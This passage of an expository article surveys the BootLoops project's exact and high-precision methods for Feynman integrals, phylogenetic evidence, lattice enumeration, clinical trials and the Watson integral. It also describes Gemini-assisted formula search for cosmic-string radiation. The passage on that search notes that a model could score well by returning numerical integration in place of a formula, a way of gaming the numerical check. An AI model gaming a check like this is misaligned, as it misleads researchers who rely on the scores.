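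Both routes depend on reduction. *Analyticity Bootstrap of Feynman Integrals*, dated the day after the BootLoops paper, calls reduction the bottleneck of many state-of-the-art calculations. It proposes finding the reduction's coefficients by requiring the integrals to behave smoothly away from their singularities. BootLoops instead uses similar information about singularities after the reduction, to find the formula for an integral.

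### The acceptance test and the thirty integrals

A formula can match the points used to find it and still be wrong. For example, a formula with 17 adjustable decimal coefficients can usually match any 17 values. Whole-number coefficients leave much less freedom, but the safest test is still to try the formula at points not used in the search.

Schwartz compares the formula's value F with an independent numerical value N at each of these held-out points. The relative error, |F − N|/|N|, must be below 10⁻³⁰ at every point. The formula must pass at two working precisions, because a match caused only by rounding would probably fail when the precision changed. Many comparisons go to sixty or a hundred digits. Auxiliary-mass flow may supply the numerical values but may not appear in the formula, since otherwise a program could pass by computing the same integral numerically a second time.

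Schwartz reports formulas, checked with this test, for 30 integrals with one to four loops. Constraints and fits determined 24 of them, and differential equations gave the other six. Fifteen of the 30 were already known, and all of these agree with the published results, which were used only for the final comparison. He found no earlier calculation in the literature for the other fifteen.

| Geometry | Integrals | Fewest matching digits in an independent check |
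|---|---|---|
| Sphere (polylogarithms) | 8 | 66 |
| Elliptic curve | 17 | 37 |
| K3 surface | 2 | 47 |
| Calabi–Yau manifold | 2 | 45 |
| Polylogarithmic at the top level, with a K3 surface in a simpler part | 1 | 33 |

Some of the digit counts in the paper are higher than these because they measure something else. The three-loop ladder, a diagram with parallel rungs, is listed with at least 461 digits, which is its agreement with the published formula. The comparison with auxiliary-mass flow reached 72 digits. Two "banana" diagrams, in which several lines join the same two points, are listed with 195 and 197 digits, the precision to which ball arithmetic confirmed the identification of their formulas. The independent checks reached 47 and 45 digits. All of these results pass the test by a wide margin.

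The thirty entries cover fewer than thirty different diagrams. Five are for the sunrise, a diagram in which three lines join two points. Four of these differ in the masses of the lines, and the fifth is the next term in an expansion that physicists use to handle infinite quantities. Several results also hold only for particular masses. One integral for the production of two W bosons is solved only along a single line through the possible energies and angles, not over their whole range.

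The new results include a kite-shaped diagram with unequal masses and a three-loop contribution to the scattering of light by light. They are harder to assess than the known results because nobody else has published answers to compare them with.

### What thirty matching digits leave open

Schwartz puts the probability that two independently computed numbers agree to thirty digits by coincidence at about 10⁻³⁰, which is a reasonable estimate. Even if the search had tried a million wrong formulas, the chance that one of them would match at a single point would be only about 10⁻²⁴, and a formula normally has to match at several.

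But the two numbers may share an error. Suppose a researcher wants the integral I from the earlier example, but the setup contains 1 + x² where it should have 1 + x. The search will find π³/16, about 1.93789, which is the correct formula for the wrong integral. A numerical integration from the same setup will agree with it to as many digits as anyone computes. If the chance of a mistake like this is one in a thousand, the result has about the same chance of being wrong, and computing another hundred digits will not reduce it.

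To guard against shared errors, BootLoops checks the integral against its diagram at the start. One program also recomputes the list of singularities by a separate method. The numerical values for the final test come from a separate reduction, so a mistake in the reduction behind the formula should make the formula disagree with those values.

The fitted values and the test values often still come from the same method, auxiliary-mass flow. If a bug doubled every value, the search would return a formula with doubled coefficients, which would look just as simple as the correct ones, and the formula would pass the test because the test values would be doubled too. A bug that scrambled the digits would be less dangerous, since no formula with small coefficients would fit the scrambled numbers.

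The two independent programs, pySecDec and FIESTA, can catch that. They integrate directly over many variables, which usually gives only a few digits in a reasonable computing time, but that is enough to detect a factor of two. The fifteen known integrals are an even better check on the method as a whole, because other physicists derived those answers with other programs. They give good reason to trust the procedure, but they cannot rule out a mistake in setting up one of the new integrals.

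Even with no shared error, numerical agreement is not a proof, as Schwartz himself says. Numbers can be extremely close for a mathematical reason without being equal. The best-known example is e^(π√163), which differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by only about three parts in 10³⁰. The two would narrowly fail the thirty-digit test but pass a slightly looser one. Comparing sixty digits would clearly show that they differ, which is a good reason to check well beyond the minimum.

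For I, a proof takes only a few lines. Writing 1/(1 + x) as 1 − x + x² − ... and integrating each term gives

I = 2(1 − 1/2³ + 1/3³ − 1/4³ + ...).

The sum in brackets equals three quarters of ζ(3), so I is exactly 3ζ(3)/2. One could prove a formula for a Feynman integral by showing that it satisfies the same differential equation as the integral and matches its value at one point, but this may take far more work than the numerical test.

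Proofs sometimes come years after the numerical discovery. Broadhurst found formulas for two seven-loop quantities by fitting digits, and these were later proved using methods developed by Erik Panzer and Oliver Schnetz. Acres and Broadhurst describe several other relations that were found numerically and later proved by Yajun Zhou. These cases support treating a well-tested formula as very probably correct. A physicist can use such a formula to make a prediction for an experiment before it is proved, though a mathematician may still want the proof.

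### Numerical feedback during the search for cosmic-string formulas

A system at Google also used numerical values to find formulas, but it compared the model's proposals with those values throughout the search. The problem concerned cosmic strings, thin defects that may have formed in the early universe. A loop of cosmic string would emit gravitational waves at a series of frequencies, numbered N = 1, 2, 3, .... The power at each frequency depends on an integral over all directions, I(N, α), where α is an angle that describes the loop's shape.

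The integral is awkward to compute because the integrand's numerator and denominator both become zero in some directions, and it oscillates rapidly for large N. The physicist Robert Scherrer described the problem in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), where work with OpenAI's GPT-5 produced a partial answer. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) then gave an exact solution with infinitely many terms, but no simple formula for large N.

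Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026) give the fullest account in *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery*. They combined Google's Gemini Deep Think model with a tree search, a program that keeps many partial solutions and selects which to develop next. At each step, the model wrote a mathematical expression and a Python function to evaluate it. The system compared the function's output with a numerical calculation of the integral at random values of N and α. If the code failed or the values disagreed, the model received the error message or the size of the discrepancy and could try again.

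The search explored about 600 candidates, and the numerical check eliminated more than 80% of them. Some of those contained algebra mistakes, and others lost accuracy by subtracting large, nearly equal numbers. After the model found a solution, the researchers described its method in the prompt and told the model to use a different one. This produced six methods in all.

Three of the methods expand the integrand in powers of a variable and become unreliable as N grows, and one already fails at N = 20. The most elegant method uses Gegenbauer polynomials, whose weighting factor cancels the troublesome denominator. Its first version contained an infinite sum for every coefficient in the solution.

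A researcher then gave the results to a larger version of Gemini and asked it to check the proofs and look for simplifications. The model found that one of the other methods was missing a factor of 4j + 1, where j indexes the terms. After correcting this, it used the connection between the two methods to replace each infinite sum with a finite one. Brenner and colleagues call the result a closed form, which is true of the individual coefficients, but the integral is still an infinite series built from them.

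The missing factor shows a limit of numerical feedback. The check tests only what the Python function returns, so it can miss a mistake in the written derivation if the code is right. Brenner and colleagues do not explain how this error was missed. A high score also does not prove that the model has found a formula, since a function that integrated numerically would score well too. In at least one of the searches, the researchers told the model not to integrate numerically.

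For large N, they obtained a much simpler result:

I(N, α) ≈ (4π/sin²α) × [γ + ln(Nπ sin α) + cos α · ln tan(α/2)],

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. This took several rounds of direction. The model's first formula was not accurate enough, so the researchers asked for the next term, which came out as an infinite series. They then asked whether the series could be summed, and the model found the compact expression with a technique borrowed from Feynman integrals. A comparison with the exact series at N = 10, 100 and 1,000 showed the formula becoming more accurate as N increased.

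The numerical checks were less strict than in BootLoops. The Python functions returned ordinary floating-point numbers, which limited the automatic comparison to about sixteen digits, and the published comparisons are graphs. But the model produced derivations as well as formulas. A mathematician can check line by line that the Gegenbauer method is correct for every N and α, whereas a fitted formula comes with no such derivation. When a search fails, BootLoops has the advantage of an explicit list of functions, so a failed fit can show that no combination of them with coefficients below a stated size works. A language model could make 600 unsuccessful proposals and still have missed a simple formula.

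## Computing the evidence for evolutionary trees as exact fractions

The formulas that BootLoops finds for Feynman integrals are supported by numerical agreement, not proof. Some integrals in statistics are easier because their values are ordinary fractions that a program can compute exactly. Biologists need such integrals to judge which of several evolutionary trees best explains a set of DNA sequences.

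### Evidence as an average

The average that defines Bayesian evidence is weighted by the prior, which describes how plausible each parameter value was before anyone saw the data. For the earlier sequence of ten tosses with eight heads, the evidence was 1/1024 for a fair coin and 1/495 for a coin of unknown bias with a uniform prior. Their ratio, called a Bayes factor, is about 2.1 in favor of a biased coin.

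Averaging lowers the evidence for a flexible hypothesis. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time would produce this sequence with probability 0.0067, nearly seven times the figure for a fair coin. But an unknown bias could also be 10% or 30%, and coins with those biases rarely give eight heads, so they pull the average down. The biologist Paul Lewis (2026), in his lecture slides *Model Selection*, describes the evidence as the average fit of a model to the data. In models of evolution, too, each extra parameter adds another prior to average over, according to *Model Selection* (2015), from the phylogenetics program RevBayes, so a complicated model scores well only if its extra parameters improve the fit over much of their range.

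A Bayes factor multiplies the odds a person started with, so it doesn't by itself give the probability that a hypothesis is true. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the probability of a biased coin at about two thirds, while someone who thought one coin in a hundred was biased should now put it at about 2%.

### From DNA to an integral

For an evolutionary tree, the data are aligned DNA sequences, with one row for each species and one column for each site. Every entry is one of the four bases, A, C, G or T. The simplest model of how bases change is Jukes–Cantor, in which each base is equally likely to turn into any of the other three.

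The length t of a branch is the expected number of substitutions per site along it. The formulas are simpler in terms of x = e^(−4t/3), which is 1 when t is 0 and approaches 0 as t grows. At the end of the branch, a site has its original base with probability (1 + 3x)/4 and each of the other three bases with probability (1 − x)/4. As x falls from 1 to 0, the probability of the original base falls from 1 to 1/4, and that of each other base rises from 0 to 1/4.

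These two expressions play the same part as x and 1 − x do for the coin. The prior also matches if the branch length has an exponential prior with a mean of 3/4, because x is then equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose two sequences have three sites, of which two match and one differs. Given the first sequence, the evidence for the second is the integral from 0 to 1 of

((1 + 3x)/4)² × (1 − x)/4 = (1 + 5x + 3x² − 9x³)/64.

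Integrating each term gives (1 + 5/2 + 1 − 9/4)/64, or 9/256. If the sequences were unrelated, each base in the second would have probability 1/4 whatever the first contained, and the evidence would be 1/64, or 4/256. The three sites therefore give a Bayes factor of 9/4 in favor of a relationship, about as weak as the evidence from the coin.

### Four species and three trees

Four species have three possible unrooted trees, which don't specify where the common ancestor is. The trees differ in whether they pair species 1 with species 2, 3 or 4. Each has five branches, one leading to each species and one in the middle.

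The ancestors' bases at the two forks in the tree are unknown, so the probability of a column is a sum over all sixteen combinations of ancestral bases. Each term is the product of 1/4 for the base at one fork and a factor for each of the five branches. The result is a polynomial in five variables, x₁ to x₅. Since the model treats all bases alike, a column AAGG has the same probability as CCTT, and only the pattern of matches matters. Four species can show fifteen such patterns, so an alignment of any length can be reduced to fifteen counts without losing anything the model uses.

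For example, suppose the four species have A, A, G and G at a single site. Each x averages 1/2 and appears in the polynomial only to the first power, so the evidence is the polynomial's value with every x set to 1/2. At that setting, a base stays the same along a branch with probability 5/8 and changes to each of the other three bases with probability 1/8. The sixteen terms add up to 31/4096 for the tree that pairs species 1 with 2, and 11/4096 for each of the other two trees. The evidence from this site is therefore about 2.8 times as strong for the first tree as for either of the others. If all three trees were equally likely beforehand, the first now has a probability of 31/53, or about 58%.

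The tie between the other two trees is exact. Swapping species 3 and 4 turns one tree into the other but leaves the column AAGG unchanged, so the evidence for the two trees must be equal. Schwartz points out that an exact program returns the same fraction for both trees in such a case. Floating-point arithmetic generally returns two nearby numbers, and no amount of random sampling could establish that the values are equal. A person who notices the symmetry can prove the tie without a computer, but the exact program shows the tie even if nobody has noticed the symmetry.

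With more columns, the likelihood is a product of many polynomials, and higher powers appear. A term k·x₁ᵃx₂ᵇx₃ᶜx₄ᵈx₅ᵉ, where k is a fraction, contributes k divided by (a + 1)(b + 1)(c + 1)(d + 1)(e + 1). Every contribution is a fraction, so the total is too. But with N columns, each exponent can be as large as N, so there can be up to (N + 1)⁵ terms, which is more than ten billion for 100 columns.

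### Recovering a fraction from remainders

The numerators and denominators in such a sum can become extremely long, so the program works with remainders after division by prime numbers instead.

In the two-sequence example, the denominator of the evidence must divide 768. This is 64 times 12, the least common multiple of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The evidence is therefore a whole number over 768, and that number lies between 0 and 768 because a probability cannot exceed 1. Written over 768, the four terms of the integral have numerators 12, 30, 12 and −27.

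A program that keeps only remainders after division by 7 replaces these with 5, 2, 5 and −6, which add up to 6. Division by 11 gives 1 + 8 + 1 − 5 = 5. Division by 13 gives 12 + 4 + 12 − 1 = 27, which leaves a remainder of 1. The only whole number below 7 × 11 × 13 = 1001 with remainders 6, 5 and 1 is 27. The evidence is therefore 27/768, or 9/256 as before.

This is the Chinese remainder theorem. Real calculations use much larger primes, though each is still small enough for a processor to handle in one step, and the program uses as many as the size of the answer requires. Schwartz repeats the reconstruction with a completely different set of primes and accepts the fraction only if the two results match. With too few primes, they would almost certainly differ. He also compares the fraction with a separate high-precision numerical integration, which can catch a mistake in the modular calculation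 itself.

### Why methods for Feynman integrals carry over

The evidence for a tree, like a Feynman integral, can be written as an integral of polynomials raised to powers. Some of the exponents record how many times each pattern occurs in the DNA, just as some of those in a Feynman integral record how many times each line of the diagram counts. Physicists have long used integration by parts to relate integrals whose exponents differ by whole numbers.

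The coin is simple enough to show the step. The expression x⁸(1 − x)³ is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, so its derivative integrates to zero between them. The derivative is

8x⁷(1 − x)³ − 3x⁸(1 − x)².

It follows that eight times the evidence for seven heads and three tails equals three times the evidence for eight heads and two tails. The evidence for eight heads and two tails is 1/495, so we can get the evidence for seven heads and three tails without another integral: it is 3/8 of 1/495, or 1/1320.

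Rules like this can also build up the evidence one toss at a time. After k heads in n tosses, another head multiplies the evidence by (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is the predicted probability of a head on the next toss, known as Laplace's rule of succession. Eight heads in a row give 1/2 × 2/3 × ... × 8/9 = 1/9, and two tails then multiply this by 1/10 and 2/11, giving 1/495 again. The calculation takes ten multiplications.

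For four species, the rules replace the single multiplication with multiplication by a matrix, because the program has to keep track of several basic integrals at once. As with Feynman integrals, each family has a finite number of basic integrals, and every other integral in the family is a combination of them. Schwartz obtained the rules by having Annihilator shift pattern counts instead of exponents of lines.

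### The usual estimates and their error bars

For about thirty years, biologists have estimated the evidence for trees with Monte Carlo methods, which use random samples. The RevBayes developers' 2015 tutorial states that exact solutions were not known for phylogenetic models. Mathematicians had already developed exact methods for small statistical models of other kinds, but biologists did not routinely use them.

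The simplest Monte Carlo method draws parameter values from the prior and averages the resulting probabilities. For the coin, 100 random values of x typically give the evidence to within about 12%. Ten thousand values reduce the error to about 1.2%, so each further digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many values.

The evidence is much harder to compute for trees than for coins. With a long alignment, only a tiny range of branch lengths fits the data well, and random draws from the prior almost never land there. Stepping-stone sampling, which the widely used program MrBayes offers, avoids this problem by bringing in the data gradually. It raises the likelihood to a series of powers between 0 and 1, estimates the ratio by which the total changes from each power to the next, and multiplies these ratios together. Each ratio is manageable to estimate because the probable branch lengths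 change little between neighboring powers.

The work still grows with the number of parameters, as Fourment, Magee and colleagues (2019) explain in *19 dubious ways to compute the marginal likelihood of a phylogenetic tree*. Marginal likelihood is another name for the evidence. The nineteen methods they tested differed widely in accuracy on real data, and slower methods were not necessarily better.

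All these methods also estimate their own error, usually from the spread of the samples. If a sampler never visits a region that contributes much of the total, its estimate will be too low, and the error bar may also be too small because no samples come from that region. Schwartz notes that a sampler can pass the standard tests for reliability while missing a separate region entirely. An exact fraction has no such error because the program has added up every term.

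Two estimates of the same quantity can differ noticeably even under the Jukes–Cantor model. *Deep Generative Models for Phylogenetic Inference with Complex Evolutionary Processes* (2026) used DNA simulated on known trees to create a benchmark for neural networks that infer trees. The benchmark was the average negative logarithm of the probability that an ideal Bayesian analysis would assign to the true tree. One estimate counted how often MrBayes's samples hit the true tree, and the other used stepping-stone sampling. The results were 9.4 and 8.9, a gap five times as large as the researchers were willing to accept. A gap of 0.5 in the logarithm is a factor of about 1.65 in the probability. The researchers suspected the approximations behind the estimates, so the gap may not all be random noise.

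### Mixtures

The same approach works when a statistician asks whether data come from one population or several. Suppose someone takes two coins from a bag and tosses each twice. The first gives two heads and the second gives two tails. If all the coins in the bag have the same unknown bias x, the evidence is the integral of x²(1 − x)², which is 1/30.

If the bag may hold two kinds of coins, there are three unknowns, namely the biases x and y and the proportion w of the first kind. The probability of the data is

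[wx² + (1 − w)y²] × [w(1 − x)² + (1 − w)(1 − y)²].

Multiplying this out and averaging over all three unknowns, each uniform from 0 to 1, gives 8/135. The Bayes factor is 16/9, or about 1.8 in favor of two kinds, so four tosses give little evidence about the bag.

Sampling can be particularly difficult for mixtures because the labels are interchangeable. If x = 0.9 and y = 0.1 explain the data well, the reversed values explain them equally well. A sampler may find only one of these explanations, while an exact sum includes both. Mixalot computes the evidence for mixtures as a finite sum when the data fall into a limited number of categories, although statisticians had long treated this evidence as intractable.

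Schwartz describes applications beyond coins. One uses counts of common words, such as articles and prepositions, to compute the evidence for each proposed division of a disputed text among authors, so a reader can compare shared authorship directly with single authorship. In ecology, researchers usually use simulation to approximate the likelihoods of different species counts on a forest plot, but an exact rule connects these likelihoods. In population genetics, exact fractions give the expected frequencies of gene variants under strong natural selection, where floating-point programs fail for large samples.

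### The limits of the exact method

The BootLoops paper describes these calculations but reports no results for real trees or mixtures. Schwartz leaves those results to companion papers on trees, written with the biologists Scott Edwards and Paul Lewis, and on mixtures, written with Subhabrata Sen. The main paper shows that exact evidence can be computed for small trees, but not how often it changes biologists' conclusions.

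The trees are very small by the standards of the field. The theory gives exact fractions for four and five species, and the program, JaCK & Jill, handles four. Five species have fifteen possible trees, each with seven branches, and ten species have more than two million. The computing resources needed for each calculation also rise steeply with the number of species.

Exact fractions also require a simple model of DNA change. Besides Jukes–Cantor, the program covers the Kimura model, in which changes between A and G or between C and T can have a different rate from other changes. In real DNA, the four bases are not equally common, and some sites change much faster than others. For models with these features, BootLoops returns a guaranteed interval instead of a fraction, and a comparison is inconclusive if the intervals for two trees overlap.

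The choice of prior can matter more than any rounding error. The convenient prior makes every x equally likely, which assumes that branches average 0.75 substitutions per site and gives branches shorter than 0.01 a probability of only about 1.3%. This is a strange assumption for apes, since humans and chimpanzees differ at roughly one site in a hundred. The exact method also allows exponential priors with other averages. With an average of 0.075, the single column AAGG favors the tree that pairs species 1 and 2 by a factor of 21 instead of 2.8. Short branches make it unlikely that the same change happened twice, so one change on the middle branch becomes a much better explanation. Both Bayes factors are exact, and a biologist has to decide which prior makes sense. Lewis (2024) warns students that a poor choice can make a good model score badly.

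The list of hypotheses can also omit the true one. In a lecture on the star-tree paradox, Lewis (2026) analyzes a fair coin while allowing only two possibilities, a bias toward heads or a bias toward tails. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, eight heads in ten tosses give a probability of 1981/2048, or about 97%, that the coin is biased toward heads. Yet a fair coin gives a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, about 11% of the time. The evolutionary counterpart of the fair coin is a star tree, in which all the lineages split at once and the middle branch has no length. An analysis that allows only the three branching trees may strongly favor one of them even though none is right.

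Lewis shows two published cases in which Bayesian support for a grouping was much higher than support from the bootstrap, a method that repeats the analysis on random resamples of the sites. In both cases the branches were very short, which made the high Bayesian figures suspicious. But the bootstrap can also understate support. If only one reliable site in a thousand supports a grouping, about 37% of the resamples will omit that site. Exact arithmetic would not settle which method to believe in such a case.

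### When exactness changes a conclusion

Biologists usually compare the natural logarithms of the evidence because the probabilities are tiny. A difference of 0.3 in log-evidence means a Bayes factor of about 1.35. If the sampling error in that difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate will favor the tree with less evidence about 27% of the time. An exact calculation always ranks the trees correctly. The table shows how quickly this advantage disappears as the true difference grows.

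| True difference in log-evidence | Bayes factor | Chance that sampling favors the wrong tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 27% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 20 | about one in a billion |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | effectively zero |

When the difference is 50, an error of 0.5 is too small to matter, so replacing the estimate with an exact fraction wouldn't change the conclusion. But the last two rows assume the stated error is accurate. If the sampler has missed an important region, the real error could be far larger than 0.5, and an exact calculation would reveal it.

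Even at 0.3, if the two trees were equally likely beforehand, the better one now has a probability of only 57%, so a careful biologist who knew the right order would still call the question open. But the exact result prevents false confidence. About 6% of sampling runs would report a Bayes factor above three for one tree or the other, enough to pass the conventional threshold for evidence worth mentioning. A longer run would also help, but cutting the error from 0.5 to 0.05 takes about a hundred times as many samples.

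Small errors matter more when a study combines many genes. Suppose 1,000 genes share one tree and each favors it over a rival by just 0.01 in log-evidence, for a total of 10, or a Bayes factor of about 22,000. If each gene's estimate had an independent sampling error of 0.5, the error in the total would be about 16, large enough to hide the preference. Exact fractions would recover it. But if the 0.01 per gene were a bias from an unrealistic model of DNA change, exact fractions would preserve that too, and the Bayes factor of 22,000 would favor the wrong tree.

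## Listing every case and proving that a formula cannot exist

Four species have only three possible unrooted trees, so a biologist can easily compare them all. Other questions have too many cases to check by eye, and missing one could change the answer. BootLoops therefore looks for a proof that the list of cases is complete. Sometimes the cases are formulas, and the aim is to prove that none of a certain kind exists.

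### A sum that detects missing cases

Suppose we want to list every shape that connects four points with three lines. Mathematicians call these shapes trees too. There are two: a star, in which one point is joined to the other three, and a path, in which the points form a chain. To be sure the list is complete, we need to prove that there isn't a third.

The check uses symmetries, the ways to rearrange a shape's points that leave its lines unchanged. The star has 6 because its three outer points can go in any order. The path has 2 because it can stay as it is or be reversed. Counting each shape as one divided by its number of symmetries gives a total of 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3.

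There are 24 ways to put the labels 1 to 4 on a shape's points, but arrangements that differ only by a symmetry of the shape give the same labeled tree. The star therefore gives 24/6 = 4 labeled trees and the path gives 24/2 = 12. Cayley's formula gives nⁿ⁻² labeled trees on n points, which is 16 for four points. Dividing 16 by 24 gives 2/3 again. Since the formula doesn't depend on the list of shapes, the match proves that the list is complete. A program that missed the star would get only 1/2.

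The program must also prove that no two entries are the same, for instance by counting how many lines meet at each point, because a correct total doesn't rule out duplicates. Five points have three shapes, with 24, 2 and 2 symmetries, and the reciprocals of these numbers should add up to 125/120, or 25/24. A program that listed the path twice and missed the other shape with two symmetries would still get the right total.

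Schwartz uses a similar identity for lattices, which are regular grids of points in any number of dimensions. Mathematicians sort lattices into families, each called a genus, whose members give the same result on any test based on remainders. Carl Ludwig Siegel's 1935 mass formula gives the sum, over all members of a genus, of one divided by the member's number of symmetries. For one genus in eight dimensions, the sum is 1/696,729,600. The lattice E₈ belongs to this genus and has 696,729,600 symmetries, so it is the only member.

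### Flux vacua in string theory

String theory needs extra dimensions, which physicists usually assume are curled up too small to see. Their size and shape depend on quantities called moduli. Fluxes, which resemble magnetic fields running through the holes in the extra dimensions, can hold the moduli at fixed values. Fluxes come in whole-number amounts, so the allowed choices form a lattice. Each point in the lattice is a candidate vacuum, a possible stable state of the universe.

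Physicists want to know what these vacua have in common and whether any of them matches the real world. According to *Data analysis of millions of Type IIB flux vacua* (2026), they have developed formulas for the approximate number and distribution of vacua, and some have trained generative models to sample them. Sampling works well for learning what is typical. But if one choice of flux in ten million fixed every modulus, a random sample of a million would miss all such choices about 90% of the time.

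A complete list would settle whether any exist. BootLoops's Terrier program makes such lists with exact lattice arithmetic, and Schwartz again uses Siegel's formula to check that nothing is missing. Each entry is only a candidate, because whether it has a vacuum depends on inequalities between numbers that physicists know only approximately. Another program therefore uses intervals to prove that a solution exists.

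### Planted instances and the Voynich manuscript

Many searches have no known total to check against. If a program examines a billion cases and finds nothing, there may have been nothing to find, or a bug may have made it skip some cases. Schwartz recommends planting artificial targets of the same kind and size as the real one and checking that the program finds them.

If a bug hides a tenth of the cases, a program will still find all 20 randomly planted targets about 12% of the time, but it will find all 50 only 0.5% of the time. If the bug hides one case in a thousand, the program will pass the 50-target test 95% of the time. Planted targets therefore expose large gaps but often miss small ones. They also don't test the argument behind the search. If a researcher wrongly believes that the billion cases cover every possibility, the program may find every planted target and still miss the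 real one.

The same precaution applies to proposed readings of the Voynich manuscript, a fifteenth-century book of about 240 pages in a script that nobody can read. Schwartz treats a reading as a probability model. A program fits the model to some of the pages and measures how well it predicts the others. Poor predictions count against the reading only if the test can recognize real text that has been encrypted. If researchers encrypted 20 ordinary texts and the test recognized 19, a reading that failed would probably be wrong. If the test recognized only 5, a correct reading would fail about three quarters of the time, so failure would be weak evidence against a reading.

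The Naibbe cipher, described in The Debrief's *Voynich Manuscript*, provides a realistic disguise for such a test. Its inventor, Greshko, designed it to be worked by hand with methods available centuries ago, and its output shares many of the manuscript's statistical properties. Researchers should also plant meaningless text, because if gibberish can pass the test, passing it is not evidence for any reading. The manuscript itself may be gibberish. In *Not Deciphering The Voynich Manuscript*, rba (2026) argues that it is an elaborate medieval doodle, but concedes that the evidence falls short of the modern standard for proving fraud.

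The planted texts should also share the manuscript's physical defects. *No Wonder We Can't Read the Voynich Manuscript* (Lee, 2026) reports new evidence suggesting that someone bound the pages in the wrong order. A test that relies on text continuing from one page to the next might recognize planted texts whose pages are in order but miss real text in the manuscript.

### Exact error rates for clinical trials

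In some early clinical trials, every patient receives the new drug, and the trial succeeds if enough of them respond. Suppose success requires at least 5 of 10 patients to respond, and the drug is no better than the existing treatment, to which 20% of patients respond. How often will the trial succeed by luck?

A 20% chance is like drawing one marked card from five. One draw for each of ten patients gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 equally likely results, and 320,249 of these include at least five responses. The false-positive rate is 320,249/9,765,625, or about 3.28%.

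Researchers often estimate such rates by simulation instead. With 2,000 simulated trials, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, so one run might give 2.9% and another 3.7% for the same design. This difference matters little if the limit is 5%. But if a designer tries many designs whose true rate is 5.5%, about one in six will appear to meet the limit by chance, and the designer may well choose one of those.

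Many trials can also stop early. In a Simon two-stage design, which *Introducing precision-weighted bias as a performance measure* (2026) uses as its example of an adaptive trial, researchers stop if too few of the first group of patients respond. Suppose the trial above stops if none of the first five patients responds. With an ineffective drug, this happens 33% of the time. The rule changes a success into a failure only when none of the first five patients responds and all of the next five would have. This pattern accounts for 1,024 of the possible results, so the false-positive rate falls from 3.28% to 3.27%. In 2,000 simulated trials, the pattern would usually not occur at all.

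Richard Simon used exact sums for designs this simple when he introduced the two-stage design in 1989. Simulation is more common for complicated Bayesian trials, which may compare two treatments and check the results several times. *adabay* (2026), a package for such designs, uses exact formulas for the probabilities at each check but simulates whole trials to estimate how often they succeed. Exact methods can often replace that simulation. A trial with two groups of 50 patients has only 51 × 51 = 2,601 possible pairs of response counts, and a program can add up the probabilities of the pairs that count as a success. If the trial checks results along the way, the program can do the same at each stage.

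A million simulated trials would reduce the standard error in the ten-patient example to about 0.02 percentage points, which is good enough for most purposes. The assumed response rate can matter much more. If existing treatment helps 25% of patients instead of the assumed 20%, the exact false-positive rate is 7.8%. Schwartz compares exact and simulated error rates for published designs in a companion paper, but the main BootLoops paper does not report how often the two differed or whether any design exceeded its stated limit. It also gives no results for the flux vacua or the Voynich manuscript.

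BootLoops also includes an exhaustive search for the best cut points in Medicare's star ratings.

### The Watson integral

The main paper does report a result for the Watson integral, which describes a random walk on a three-dimensional grid. At each step, the walker picks one of the three axes with probabilities a, b and c, then moves one unit along it in either direction with equal chance. The integral is

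W = (1/π³) ∫∫∫ dθ₁ dθ₂ dθ₃ / (w − a cos θ₁ − b cos θ₂ − c cos θ₃),

where each angle runs from 0 to π. For large w it equals 1/w + (a² + b² + c²)/(2w³) + .... The numerators are the probabilities of being at the starting point after zero steps, two steps and so on. Setting w to 1 adds these up and gives the average number of visits to the starting point, including the start itself. If the axes are equally likely, the average is about 1.516.

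The same integral in one dimension is 1/√(w² − 1). In two dimensions, the formula contains a complete elliptic integral, a function that also gives the period of a pendulum. G. N. Watson evaluated the three-dimensional integral for equal rates in 1939, and later mathematicians found formulas for cases where two of the rates are equal. In those cases the answer is a product of two complete elliptic integrals. Mathematicians still did not know whether a similar formula existed for three different rates.

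Schwartz found the answer while searching for such a formula. The answer depends on the differential equations that the functions satisfy. The order of an equation is the highest derivative in it, and a linear equation of order n has n independent solutions. For example, sin x and sin 2x each satisfy an equation of order 2. Their product is (cos x − cos 3x)/2, and the simplest linear equation for it has order 4, because two solutions of one equation and two of the other can form four products. A complete elliptic integral satisfies an equation of order 2, so a product of two satisfies an equation of order 4.

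Annihilator used exact series coefficients to find an equation of order 5 for W, and it proved that W satisfies no equation of lower order. For general rates the equation is irreducible, meaning it does not break down into equations of lower order. W therefore cannot be the product that mathematicians were looking for.

The order alone does not exclude more complicated formulas. If u and v solve an equation of order 2, then u⁴, u³v, u²v², uv³ and v⁴ all solve the same equation of order 5. *Schwarzian conditions for linear differential operators with selected differential Galois groups* (2017) studies equations of this kind. The fourth power of an elliptic integral can satisfy an irreducible equation of order 5, as W does.

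To exclude such formulas, Schwartz used the equation's differential Galois group, the symmetry group made up of the ways to mix the solutions that preserve every algebraic relation between them and their derivatives. For the Watson equation, this group is the full SO(5), the rotations of five-dimensional space, which take ten independent numbers to describe. For the five products of u and v, how u and v mix determines how the products mix, so three numbers are enough, apart from an overall scaling. Combining several second-order equations can produce a larger group, but only one built from small groups of this type, and SO(5) cannot be built that way. *Differential algebra on lattice Green functions and Calabi-Yau operators (unabridged version)* (2013) had already used this kind of group to classify the equations for related integrals, including one for a five-dimensional lattice.

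### What the proof rules out

For general rates, the result excludes three kinds of formula for W as a function of w:

- a product of two complete elliptic integrals, multiplied by any algebraic function
- a ₃F₂, a type of hypergeometric function that satisfies an equation of order 3
- any other expression built from solutions of second-order equations

Unlike a failed integer-relation search, the proof excludes these formulas however large their coefficients are.

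The formulas for equal rates remain valid because equal rates are a special case. Schwartz also mentions a specially constructed set of rates for which W can be written with values of the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The proof also does not exclude formulas that use solutions of fourth-order equations. *On the diagonals of rational functions* (2025) gives an example of a fifth-order equation whose group lies inside SO(5) and whose solutions come from a fourth-order equation. If f and g solve the fourth-order equation, then fg′ − gf′ solves the fifth-order one. A formula for W might take this form, though it would use less familiar functions than Watson's.

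Little changes for people who only need numbers, because they can use the order-five equation to calculate W to high precision without a closed form.

### Checking the proof without the model

The series coefficients only suggested the order-five equation. Schwartz proved that W satisfies it by creative telescoping, a method that turns a claim about an integral into an identity that anyone can check by differentiation. The one-dimensional walk shows how it works. The claim is that

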